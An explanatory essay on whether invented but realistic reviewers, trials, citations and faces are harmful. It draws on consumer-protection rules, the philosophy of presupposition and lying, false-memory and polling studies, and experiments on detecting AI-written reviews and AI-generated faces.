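# Invented but realistic people, citations, events and data: plausibility as a test of harm

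## The question: can an invention mislead if it misrepresents nothing real?

Invented people, events and documents mislead people when someone presents them as real. Some copy or slander a real person. Others, such as a customer who never lived or a scientific paper that nobody wrote, don't represent anyone or anything real. Regulators and industry bodies disagree about when this second kind counts as harmful or needs a label. One possible test is plausibility, meaning how easily the invention passes for real.

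Suppose a man choosing a dehumidifier online reads a review signed with the name of Ellen Marsh, who lives two doors away from him. The reviewer claims to have run the machine for two winters, calls it quiet, and would buy it again. He knows Ellen slightly and trusts her, so he orders one. But the seller wrote the review, and Ellen has never owned a dehumidifier. Now suppose the seller had signed the same review with the name of Carol Whitford, an invented resident of the same town. The man has never heard of her, but he has no reason to doubt that she exists, and he still orders the machine.

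Ellen has an obvious complaint, because someone used her name to vouch for a product she knows nothing about. This happens to real people in what American agencies call brushing scams. According to USPS (2025), the US postal service, a seller sends a cheap item to someone who never ordered it, so that the recipient looks like a verified purchaser, and then posts a glowing review in that person's name. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, imagines a recipient asking, "Who cares if they write a fake review in my name?" It answers that the scammer probably has the recipient's personal information and that identity theft may follow. In another alert, the agency recommends changing passwords and checking one's credit. All of this advice is for people in Ellen's position. That emphasis is natural in alerts written for people who receive parcels, but it also shows how readily the harm is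 associated with the person whose name is on the review.

Nobody can make Ellen's complaint on Carol's behalf, but the buyer is in much the same position in both versions. He believes that an ordinary customer with nothing to gain ran this machine for two winters and liked it, and he buys it partly because of that belief.

A fake review often misrepresents the real product it describes. But suppose the dehumidifier is quiet and does last, as both reviews say. Then the only false part of either review is the claim that an independent customer found this out. When the review is signed with Ellen's name, that falsehood is about Ellen, but when it is signed with Carol's, it is much harder to say whom or what the falsehood is about.

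A regulator can ban fake reviews without explaining how a statement can misrepresent someone who doesn't exist. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) does this. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent that the reviewer exists, that the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience of it was. A seller who uses Ellen's name misrepresents her use of the machine and her experience of it. Inventing Carol misrepresents her existence as well, so by the agency's list the invented reviewer is, if anything, the greater deception.

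### Referents, real and fabricated

A referent is the person, thing, event or work that a name, description, image or citation points to. The referent of "Mount Kilimanjaro" is a mountain in Tanzania. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proper names "refer, or at least purport to refer, to particular objects or individuals". Some names only purport to refer. "Pegasus" has no referent, but people understand what it means to say that Pegasus has two wings.

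A fabricated referent is something that does not exist but that a person or a machine presents as if it did. The term is shorthand, because strictly speaking there is no referent, only a name or a picture of the kind that normally leads to one. Names are the simplest example. A photograph of a crowded lakeside stage, captioned with a date, points to a festival. The authors, year, title, journal and page numbers in a citation should together identify one article. If no article fits them, the citation points to nothing, even when the journal is real and the authors are living people who have published in it.

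This definition does not depend on motive. A mapmaker who marks a nonexistent village because of a copying error has produced a fabricated referent, and so has a swindler who sells building plots in that village.

Invented people, citations, events and data are easy to confuse with similar cases, and much of the argument over harm depends on which case people have in mind. The most familiar of these similar cases is a false claim about a real thing. If an advertisement describes a noisy dehumidifier as silent, the description is wrong but the machine exists, so anyone who has one can check.

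An imitation of a real thing is false in a different way, because it passes for something it is not. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, gives the example of an audio clip in which the cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news. The presenters exist, so a listener could in principle ask them whether they said these things. The review in Ellen's name is both a false claim about what she did and an imitation of her testimony.

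Carol Whitford is invented but presented as real. So is the realistic synthetic influencer in another of the Commission's examples, who tries out a real sponsored product in a video. In both cases, there is no real person to compare the invention with or to contact.

Lastly, some inventions are presented as fiction. Sherlock Holmes never lived, and neither did the inhabitants of a video game castle, but readers and players know this and aren't harmed by it. Holmes and Carol are both invented, but their makers present them differently.

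### Language models and hallucination

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that the predictions rest on statistical patterns and involve no intent to deceive. A hallucination is output from such a model that reads as plausible but is false or made up; *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "plausible yet nonfactual content". In medicine, the word instead means seeing or hearing something when no external stimulus is present.

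Researchers have used "hallucination" to mean different things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term from machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, through summaries containing statements the source did not support (even true ones), to its present use for factual errors in general. They propose that an output contains a hallucination when at least one of its claims is false in the "reference world", which is whatever sets the standard of truth for the task, such as a source document, a database or the real world.

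Two of their illustrations show the difference between a false claim about a real thing and an invented thing. In the first, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Murakami and the prize are real, but Jon Fosse won it. In the second, a user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. Freedonia is a fictional country in the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people, although it was given a retrieved document stating that Freedonia is fictional. The model presents a fictional country as real and invents a city in it. Only this second kind of hallucination produces a fabricated referent. When the invented thing is a citation to a nonexistent work, it is called a hallucinated reference.

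### Plausible to whom, and where

Plausibility is how likely the intended audience is to mistake an invented person, citation, event or piece of data for a real one, given its form and setting. The same invention can therefore become more or less plausible when its audience or setting changes.

A computer-generated picture of a castle deceives nobody in a game, but if the same picture appears on a website that sells overnight stays, people will try to book a room. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists fictitious game castles among the things that are not deep fakes, the AI Act's term for AI-made images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission accepts that photorealism makes a false appearance more likely, but an assessor should also weigh the message, the surroundings in which the content appears, who will foreseeably see it and what they will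 expect. Under this approach, computer-made background scenery in a feature film normally passes as harmless, but an untruthful depiction of an event in a documentary probably does not, because viewers expect the events to have happened.

The setting can also change without anyone intending it. Shao describes how, in February 2025, the AI-written summary in Google's search results cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Readers of the original could tell from the occasion that it was a joke, but the summary presented the story as a search engine's answer to a question.

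That episode also shows that "plausible" can mean either that such a thing could exist or that a particular audience would believe it does. The Commission's guidelines use both ideas. They set aside subjects that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, such as dragons and elephants driving cars, and treat whether the content would falsely appear authentic to its audience as a separate test. An invention can be plausible in one sense but not the other. A castle in a game could exist but fools no player, while bees that power computers turned up as a search result despite being impossible. Plausibility as defined above is about belief, so whether a thing is possible matters only as far as the audience can tell.

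Regulators differ on which audience to consider. For deep fakes, the Commission rejects the test of a hypothetical average person. If children, elderly people or people with little digital experience will foreseeably see the content, it may be enough that it would falsely appear real to them. But publishers need not allow for strangers spreading the content beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. The FTC considers reasonable consumers instead. When a trade association worried that viewers might take actors' scripted lines in a commercial for the actors' own opinions, the agency replied that no reasonable viewer would treat "an obviously fictional dramatization" as an endorsement. Under either approach, Carol Whitford is plausible to a man shopping for a dehumidifier, though she may be much less so to a fraud team that can see which account posted the review.

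Nonexistence alone is therefore not the offence, a view the FTC reached while drafting its rule on reviews. The proposed rule covered any review by someone who "does not exist", and trade associations objected that this would include satirical reviews. The FTC doubted that there were many of those, but it conceded that the wording might cover speech that deceives nobody, such as the use of virtual influencers (invented characters who promote products online). It narrowed the final text to material misrepresentations.

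### Rival tests of harm

Four tests compete to settle when a fabrication is harmful.

- Under the real-target test, a fabrication counts as harmful only if it concerns an identifiable real person or thing.
- Under the plausibility test, it counts as harmful, or needs a label, if it could pass for something real.
- Under the intent test, it counts as harmful only if whoever made or used it meant to deceive.
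- Under the reliance test, it counts as harmful only if somebody acts on the false belief, for example by buying, lending, travelling, citing or treating a patient.

The first two conflicted in Brussels in 2026 over the word "existing". The AI Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. EASA (2026), which represents advertising self-regulation in Europe, wanted "existing" to limit the definition. On its reading, even a close resemblance to reality is harmless if it is generic, so long as no specific person or thing is "undoubtedly identifiable". The European Commission takes the opposite view in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers to common questions, where it is enough that the subject resembles something that "exists, can plausibly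 exist or could have plausibly existed". The Commission's reading therefore requires a label for a synthetic influencer who looks like nobody in particular, while EASA's does not.

Everyday morality supports the intent test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes the dictionary definition of lying, "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", but adds that this definition has numerous problems and that no definition of lying is universally accepted. The Commission does not use intent at all in deciding what is a deep fake.

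The tests give different answers for the two reviews. Under the real-target test, the seller wrongs Ellen, but the invention of Carol passes if her review tells the truth about the machine. Both reviews fail the plausibility test, because the buyer would take either for a real customer's testimony. Both also fail the intent test if the seller wrote them to deceive. But if a language model had produced Carol's review as filler for a new web page, and a careless employee had published it, the review would pass because nobody meant to deceive anyone, even though the buyer would have read the same words. Under the reliance test, neither review does harm until the buyer places the order.

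## How a statement about a nonexistent thing creates a false belief

A seller who invents Carol Whitford might defend the review by saying that it misrepresents nobody, because Carol doesn't exist. Philosophers have argued about sentences about nonexistent things for more than a century. A simpler example is a sales representative who tells a doctor, "The 2019 Harlow trial showed that the drug is safe." The drug is real, but nobody ever ran such a trial. The doctor hasn't heard of it, but she can't keep up with every new trial, so she leaves believing that researchers tested the drug in 2019 and that it did well.

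The representative has clearly deceived her, but it is harder to say what the representative got wrong, because the sentence seems to describe a particular trial and there is no trial for it to describe accurately or inaccurately.

### Is the sentence false?

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, discussed phrases such as "the present King of France", which he called denoting phrases. What makes a phrase denoting is its grammatical form, so it can belong to this class and still denote nothing. "The 2019 Harlow trial" is a phrase of that sort. Russell's solution was to break up the whole sentence, and New World Encyclopedia's *P.F. Strawson* sets out the three parts for the claim that the King of France is bald. Applied to the trial, they are:

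- There was a 2019 Harlow trial.
- There was only one.
- Nothing was a 2019 Harlow trial without showing that the drug is safe.

In logical notation this is ∃x(Hx ∧ ∀y(Hy → y = x) ∧ Sx), where H stands for "is a 2019 Harlow trial" and S for "showed that the drug is safe". The formula means that there is a 2019 Harlow trial, that there is no other, and that it showed the drug to be safe. The sentence is true only if all three claims are true. It is false because there is no 2019 Harlow trial.

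The formula describes a trial rather than naming one, and nothing fits the description. On Russell's analysis, then, the representative has falsely claimed that the world contains such a trial.

In *On Referring*, Strawson (1950) objected that Russell had confused referring to a thing with asserting that it exists. A speaker who mentions the Harlow trial takes its existence for granted and asserts something else about it. Philosophers call this kind of assumption a presupposition. Strawson held that if the presupposition is false, the sentence is neither true nor false, because the thing it is supposed to describe doesn't exist.

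Everyday conversation gives Strawson some support. A colleague who knew the facts would probably reply "But there was no Harlow trial", and would find it odd to say just "No, that's false". A speaker also presupposes the trial when denying or questioning the result, as in "The 2019 Harlow trial did not show that the drug is safe" or "Did the 2019 Harlow trial show that the drug is safe?" So the doctor can doubt the result, or argue about how many patients took part, and still end up believing that there was a trial.

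Other sentences fit Strawson's view less well. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* contrasts "The King of France is bald" with "The King of France is sitting in that chair". Many people accept that the first is neither true nor false, but the second seems false to anyone who can see that the chair is empty. Judgements about such sentences depend heavily on context, and philosophers have no simple rule that predicts them. Tensmeyer (2012) recounts in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell, in his reply to Strawson, treated their disagreement over the word "false" as merely verbal.

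For the doctor, at least, it makes little difference who was right. Even if Strawson was, and the representative's sentence has no truth value, the doctor now believes that somebody tested this drug in a trial at Harlow in 2019. That belief is about what happened in the world, so it is false on either account. She also believes that the evidence for the drug is stronger than it is. The drug may be safe, just as the dehumidifier may be quiet, and another team may have tested the drug elsewhere, but she would still be counting a piece of evidence that doesn't exist.

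This answers the seller's defence. Someone who mentions a nonexistent trial misrepresents the evidence about a real drug, even though there is no trial to misrepresent. Carol's review also misrepresents what customers have reported about a real machine. The defence works only if a falsehood has to be about the thing the speaker names, and neither Russell's account nor Strawson's requires that.

### How hearers add what a speaker takes for granted

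The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation helps to explain how the doctor could come to believe that the trial took place without the representative asserting it. *Lying is the Most Fun a Girl Can Have With Presupposition* (Cooney, 2025) summarises the model. People in a conversation take certain things for granted. Stalnaker represents this shared background as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that fit what they already accept. An assertion narrows the set by removing the worlds in which it is false. A presupposition is supposed to hold in every world in the set before the assertion is made.

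Before the representative speaks, the doctor has no view on whether there was a Harlow trial, so her set includes worlds with one and worlds without. The sentence therefore doesn't fit the conversation. She could ask, "What trial?", but more often a hearer repairs the mismatch without comment. She first drops the worlds in which there was no trial, then accepts the assertion by dropping those in which the trial went badly. She has accepted two pieces of information, but the representative offered only the second for discussion.

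The philosopher David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), called this repair "accommodation". Under his rule, if someone says something that requires a presupposition that is not yet in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, within certain limits and other things being equal. Abbott (2006), in *Unaccommodating presuppositions*, traces this use of the term to Lewis, who took presupposition as the prototype of a wider phenomenon.

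Accommodation is usually harmless and saves a lot of time. Viebahn (2020), in *Lying with Presuppositions*, gives the example of Anne, who says she is meeting her brother at the station. Her colleague Bert didn't know she had a brother, but he now believes it, and asking for proof would seem strange. If Anne is an only child, the same process gives Bert a false belief about a person who doesn't exist.

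Under Lewis's rule, hearers accommodate presuppositions only within limits. Viebahn lists the usual obstacles, which are that the hearer has evidence to the contrary or thinks the speaker unreliable or insincere. He also cites the linguist Kai von Fintel's observation that speakers can use presuppositions to convey only what is uncontroversial. If the representative had mentioned "the Harlow trial that cured every patient", the doctor would have stopped to question it. But she could easily have missed a recent trial with an ordinary place name, so not having heard of it gives her little reason to doubt it. Plausibility therefore determines whether the hearer stops to question what the speaker presupposes.

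Written inventions work in much the same way. Readers assume that a nonexistent article is real because it appears in a list of references, and that Carol is real because they see her signature, even though the writer never states either. Language models have a similar weakness when a question presumes that something exists, as in the exchange about the capital of Freedonia.

### Lying with a presupposition

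Whether the representative has lied to the doctor or only misled them is a separate question, and it bears on the intent test because people often judge lying more harshly than misleading. In the usual example of the difference, a dying woman asks her doctor about her son. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows that he has since died in an accident. "Your son is fine" would be a lie. "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine" is true but leaves her with the same false belief, so most philosophers call it misleading rather than a lie.

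On the traditional definition, lying is asserting something you believe to be false. The philosopher Andreas Stokke defends a version on which the liar must say the false thing, and he argues that presuppositions are not part of what a speaker says. On his view, a false presupposition can mislead but can't be a lie. Jennifer Saul also defines lying by what the speaker says, and she requires speakers to believe that it is false and to take themselves to be vouching for its truth. People sometimes group her with Stokke for this reason, but Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues point out in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (2021) that she does not discuss whether presuppositions are part of what is said.

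The best argument for Stokke's position is that presupposing and asserting seem to involve different responsibilities. Someone who asserts a thing should be able to justify it, but someone who presupposed it can reply, in words Viebahn quotes from the philosopher Max Kölbel, "Oh, I thought this was uncontroversial". That reply would be feeble from someone who had just asserted it. *Lies are assertions and presuppositions are not* (*Inquiry*, 2024) adds that the distinction is fundamental to the philosophy of language, and that the reasons for recognising presuppositional lies are too weak to justify giving it up.

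Viebahn's best argument compares pairs of sentences that convey nearly the same thing. Harry knows that his friend John has no car, but wants Rosa to think that John is rich. If he says, "John owns a Mercedes. Did you know that?", he is lying. He could instead ask, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" It is hard to see why moving a few words should clear him of lying. If Rosa later accused him of it, he couldn't sincerely answer that he had never claimed that John owned one. The doctor in the case of the dying woman could give that kind of answer, though it would be pedantic, because she said only that she had seen the son the day before.

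Viebahn chose questions because they separate what is presupposed from what is asserted. The representative's sentence about the Harlow trial is a statement, so anyone who follows Russell can say that he asserted that the trial took place. The sentence would then be a lie even on the traditional definition. On Strawson's view, a representative who knows that there was no trial presumably regards the sentence as neither true nor false. He wouldn't meet a definition of lying that requires him to believe it is false. If he instead asks "Have you seen the results of the 2019 Harlow trial?", he makes no other relevant claim that could be the lie, so if the question is a lie, the presupposition must be what makes it one.

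Viebahn objects to treating presuppositions as part of what is said, a move that might otherwise rescue the older definitions. He uses an example from Stalnaker, in which a speaker calls Mary's partner "her husband" because the other person has just done so, although the speaker knows that they aren't married. The speaker is going along with a mistake to keep the conversation moving, and hardly anyone would call this a lie. Viebahn therefore proposes that liars commit themselves to something they believe to be false, meaning that they take responsibility for defending it. Anne commits herself to having a brother, because Bert learns of him from her, while the person who says "her husband" makes no such commitment to a marriage. Viebahn leaves a full account of commitment for later work, which is a real gap, but his proposal sorts these cases better than its rivals do. It also allows Kölbel's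 excuse when the excuse is sincere, so a representative who had read about the Harlow trial in a company brochure and believed it was real would not be lying.

Ordinary English speakers mostly agree with Viebahn. In their first experiment, Viebahn and colleagues gave 471 people short stories in which one character deceives another by asking a question. In one story, Anna wants a classmate who has been ill to think that there is a maths exam the next day, so she texts him, "Have you revised for the maths exam tomorrow?" There is no exam. The researchers asked one group only whether Anna lied, yes or no, and 89.4% said yes. They also asked a second group whether she misled and deceived him, so that participants could condemn her without calling her a liar, and 82.4% still said that she lied. For a childless beggar who asks for a pound for "my ill son", the figures were 95.1% and 96.6%. For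 a plain false statement about going to a party, they were 93.5% and 94.1%, so participants judged that the beggar lied about as often as they did for an ordinary lie.

People distinguish lies from other deceptions, and they count deceptive questions about nonexistent exams and sons as lies. The researchers tested this with 214 new participants and added cases that philosophers usually regard as merely misleading. When the researchers asked only about lying, an average of about 93% called the deceptive questions lies. The average was about 50% for true statements that invited a false conclusion, such as the one about the dead son, and about 44% for deceptive behaviour such as putting on a false accent. People are slightly less sure that the questions are lies than they are about plain statements. In a third experiment, with a seven-point scale, the exam question averaged 6.05 and the flat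 statement that there would be an exam averaged 6.87.

Cooney suspected that these results depended on the kind of presupposition involved. He had 40 native English speakers rate deceptive uses of nine expressions that carry presuppositions, on a six-point scale. In one story, Mike has no car but tells a co-worker, "Someone tried to break into my car yesterday." Participants rated this as a lie as strongly as they did an outright false claim to own a car. They split evenly on "too" and tended not to call a deceptive use of "even" a lie. The sample was small and each expression appeared in only one story, so the ranking in the middle may not hold up. But participants' judgments were clearest for phrases that pick out a particular thing, like "my car", and inventions are usually introduced with phrases of this kind, such as "the 2019 Harlow trial".

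Participants in Cooney's study also rated all the deceptions equally misleading, whether or not they considered them lies. The choice between Stokke's and Viebahn's views therefore affects how severely to blame the representative, but not how much the doctor is misled.

### Remembering things that were never there

The philosophers' account predicts that people will come to believe in a nonexistent thing if a speaker merely mentions it in the right way. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested a very similar idea in the 1970s. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes a study she ran with Guido Zanni, in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions. Six were test questions, three about things in the film and three about things that were not in it. Half of the students read these questions in the form "Did you see a broken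 headlight?", and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" A questioner who says "the" takes it for granted that there was a broken headlight. Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it had appeared in the film.

By itself, this result could mean that the students were just going along with a leading question. Loftus's later experiments are more informative because she separated the misleading question from the test by a week. In one, 150 students watched a car accident on videotape. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", although the video showed no barn. She asked the others the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, she asked everyone, "Did you see a barn?" In the first group, 17.3% said yes, compared with 2.7% in the second.

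The word "barn" might have stuck in the students' minds even without any presupposition, so Loftus ran another experiment to check. She showed 150 students a film, shot from inside a car, that ended in a collision with a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group of 50 then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The third group answered only 40 filler questions. The first two groups answered these too, which made the false presuppositions harder to notice. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions.

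| Share saying yes a week later | Filler questions only | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Asking directly about a nonexistent thing raised the number of false reports a little, but the increase could have been due to chance. Questions that presupposed the thing produced roughly twice the rate of false reports that direct questions did. Loftus proposed that a person who has to answer such a question pictures the scene, adds the presupposed object, and later remembers the picture. For real objects, she had also considered that a question might merely strengthen an existing memory. This can't explain the barn, because nobody had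 a memory of a barn to strengthen.

The woman with the carriage stands out in the table because 26% of the students who had read nothing about her still reported seeing her. There was a carriage and somebody was pushing it, so the students needed to get only one detail wrong. This is a single item, but it suggests that an invention is easier to accept when most of the details around it are real.

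Most answers in every group averaged in the table were still correct, and the students had no particular reason to distrust a university questionnaire. But Loftus set a high bar by asking whether they had seen the object. A student could truthfully answer that she had not seen a barn and still believe that there had been one by the road. The doctor never expected to see the Harlow trial for herself, so she has even less to check the representative's claim against.

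### Opinions about invented laws and names

Pollsters have found something similar using only questions. In the late 1970s George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. The question presupposed the act, which did not exist. About a third of respondents offered an opinion, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser also got opinions from around a third of respondents when they asked Americans about two real acts, on monetary control and agricultural trade, that were so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of them. A claim that 70% of the public had views on a fictional "Metallic Metals Act" still circulates, but Schuman and Presser found it to be apocryphal.

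*Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policy issues that did not exist. American researchers had found this mostly among less educated people. In the British study, people with more interest in politics were also more likely to give such opinions, according to the blog post *Fictitious Knowledge* (2009). Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, at Nuffield College, Oxford, asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them invented. They found that close attention to politics did not guarantee an accurate answer, according to UnHerd (2021). One possible reason is that people who follow the news expect to have heard of things, so they are more likely to mistake an unfamiliar name for one they have half forgotten.

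The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues turned this tendency into a personality measure, which they called over-claiming. They asked people to rate their familiarity with long lists of names, events and terms, about a fifth of which were invented. The invented items help separate knowledge from a readiness to claim it. Someone who knows the subject recognises most of the real items and hardly any of the invented ones. If a person claims to recognise most of both, they are answering yes too readily, which the real items alone would not reveal.

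These surveys are weaker evidence of false belief than Loftus's experiments. A person who wants to repeal the Public Affairs Act may believe the act exists, but he may also be guessing at what the interviewer means, expressing a general dislike of government, or trying not to look ignorant. Fewer people gave an opinion when interviewers first asked whether they had one, which suggests that many respondents held no settled belief about the act. Also, nobody in these studies had to pay for anything or choose a treatment based on the invented thing, and someone with money at stake might well have asked what the Public Affairs Act was.

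## Why resemblance to real things defeats ordinary judgement

A shopper spending money has more reason than a survey respondent to ask whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a real person. But the man choosing a dehumidifier has no list of the people in his town to check. If he wonders whether Carol Whitford exists, he will probably reread her review and decide whether it sounds like a real customer wrote it. He is then relying on cues, which are features he expects to find more often in genuine reviews than in fake ones.

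### How a cue stops working

Suppose 10% of the reviews on a shopping site are fake, which is a realistic figure. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government study that put the share on third-party shopping platforms at one in ten or more. Suppose also that a detailed personal story, like Carol's two winters with the machine, appears in 80% of genuine reviews and 20% of crude fakes.

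Out of 1,000 reviews, 900 are genuine, and 720 of those contain a story. The other 100 are fake, and 20 of those contain one. So 720 of the 740 reviews with a story are genuine, which is 97.3%. Before the man read Carol's review, he should have put the chance that it was genuine at 90%, and the story has raised it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

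P(genuine | story) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973

A story is four times as common in genuine reviews as in fakes, so finding one raises the odds that a review is genuine from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1. If the people who write fakes learn to include a story as often as real customers do, the odds stay at 9 to 1. The man can then study every detail of the two winters without learning anything about whether Carol exists.

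| Per 1,000 reviews | Genuine, with a story | Fake, with a story | Chance that a story is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fake, crude | 720 | 20 | 97.3% |
| 10% fake, good imitations | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| 30% fake, good imitations | 560 | 240 | 70% |

When good imitations grow to 30% of the pool, genuine customers write exactly as they did before, but a careful reader can give their stories only a 70% chance of being genuine. If that 30% had been crude fakes, the reader could still have given the same stories a 90.3% chance.

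A reader who hasn't noticed the change does worse than the careful one, because he still treats a story as strong evidence and is 97.3% confident in reviews that warrant only 70% confidence.

### What fakes take away from genuine evidence

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis (2020) makes the related argument that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos, including genuine ones, carry to viewers. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) set out his measure in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. A signal R carries the information that S is the case if P(R | S) is greater than P(R | not-S), and it carries more information the larger the first is relative to the second. A video of a politician taking a bribe used to be strong evidence because such a video would hardly ever exist unless the politician had taken a bribe. Deepfakes make it more likely that such a video exists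 even when the politician took no bribe.

Fallis compares this to mimicry among snakes, an analogy Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. A coral snake's coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Where harmless king snakes have similar bands, predators learn less from the colours, although the coral snake is just as dangerous.

Fake reviews make honest reviews weaker evidence. Suppose that honest reviewers call a quiet dehumidifier quiet 90% of the time and a noisy one quiet 10% of the time. A "quiet" review is then nine times as likely if the machine is quiet as if it is noisy. If 10% of all reviews are fakes that describe the machine as quiet regardless of the truth, that ratio drops from 9 to about 4.8. With 30% fakes, it drops to about 2.5, even though the honest reviewers are as accurate as before.

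Harris extends Fallis's argument to fake news, fake science and fake people, and asks whether the harm comes from fakes that exist or from the ability to make them. He finds problems with both answers. If a politician's opponents planned to release a deepfake and stopped only because a genuine video surfaced, someone who believes the genuine video could easily have been fooled, even though no fake existed. But if the ability to make fakes were enough to undermine the evidence, no photograph would prove anything, since plenty of people can doctor one. Harris concludes that the harm depends on how likely convincing fakes are to exist in a given environment. This fits the arithmetic above, where the reader has to estimate the share of fakes without being able to count them.

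Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes make videos less informative, but they deny that the threat is serious. They draw an analogy with animal signals, which remain useful despite a good deal of cheating. Faking a signal is often harder than sending an honest one, and some animals punish cheats. Being fooled may also do little harm. An insect that visits every flower can do well even if many have no pollen, so long as an empty flower wastes only a short flight. Mimics also depend on the animals they copy. If harmless banded snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding the bands. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, also argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once one recognises the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings.

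This is a good reply to predictions that nobody will believe anything. It probably holds for reviews too, because fake reviews stop working once shoppers stop reading reviews. But it is less reassuring for the individual shopper. Atencia-Linares and Artiga were writing when a convincing deepfake took skill, time and a lot of footage, while a language model can now write a review in seconds. And a signalling system such as reviews can be stable while a steady minority of the people who rely on it still buy bad products.

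### Judging reviews

Meng and colleagues tested whether any useful cues remain. They analysed the length, punctuation, slang and spelling mistakes of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, then had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 write reviews to match. They told it to include about five mistakes in every ten reviews, and to add touches of memory or nostalgia that would suggest somebody had really used the product. They mixed 25 of these fakes with 25 genuine reviews and asked 288 British adults to judge whether each of the 50 was real or fake.

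The participants were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 65.8% of the genuine reviews and 64.2% of the fakes. On a site where 10% of reviews are fake, knowing that a participant had judged a review real would raise the chance that it was genuine from 90% to 90.2%. Their average confidence was 67%, and those who were more confident, took longer or knew more about language models did no better.

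Readers expected fake reviews to be overly enthusiastic. They caught fakes with high ratings more easily than fakes with lukewarm ones, but they also tended to reject genuine reviews from customers who gave high ratings. Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias. A fraudster can get round it by adding a minor complaint to a fake review.

Seven language models judged the same reviews and scored between 35.6% and 50%. ChatGPT o1, which had produced the fakes, labelled nearly all of them real. The models tended to label reviews real, especially long ones.

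The experiment used only 25 fakes, all from one model, and the language models it tested date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The human judges had an advantage over ordinary shoppers, though, because the researchers told them that some of the reviews were fake and asked them to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to mass-produced fraud unless they verify that reviewers bought the product, which would mean checking purchase records instead of judging writing style.

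### Judging faces

An invented customer often needs a profile picture, which software has been able to generate for years. The older method, a generative adversarial network, trains two programs against each other. One produces faces, and the other tries to tell them from photographs. This trains the first program directly to make faces that pass as real. In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid reported that people could barely distinguish such faces from real ones and found them slightly more trustworthy.

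*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a newer generator, StyleGAN3. It compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some participants judged one face at a time, and others tried to pick the artificial face from a pair. Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training that pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on practice faces.

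| | Ordinary participants | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| AI faces spotted, untrained | 31% | 41% |
| AI faces spotted, trained | 51% | 64% |
| Correct choice from a pair, untrained | 42% | 54% |
| Correct choice from a pair, trained | 48% | 64% |

Untrained ordinary participants got fewer than half of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When they judged single faces, they tended to reject real ones more often than artificial ones. Training brought them up to chance, and only the trained super-recognisers did reliably better than that.

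Gray and colleagues review earlier attempts at training, which had mixed results. Nightingale and Farid's participants improved by about ten percentage points. Another team tried three kinds of training. Participants scored around 60% with each, compared with 51% without training, but the differences were not statistically significant. Most training teaches people to look for mistakes, so it works only while generators still make those mistakes.

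Other recent results look far better for human judges. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults each sorted 20 portraits into real and artificial, with 85.2% accuracy overall. The artificial ones came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Smartphone users who looked for odd texture or a painted appearance did better than those who didn't. In a later analysis of the same experiment, accuracy fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties.

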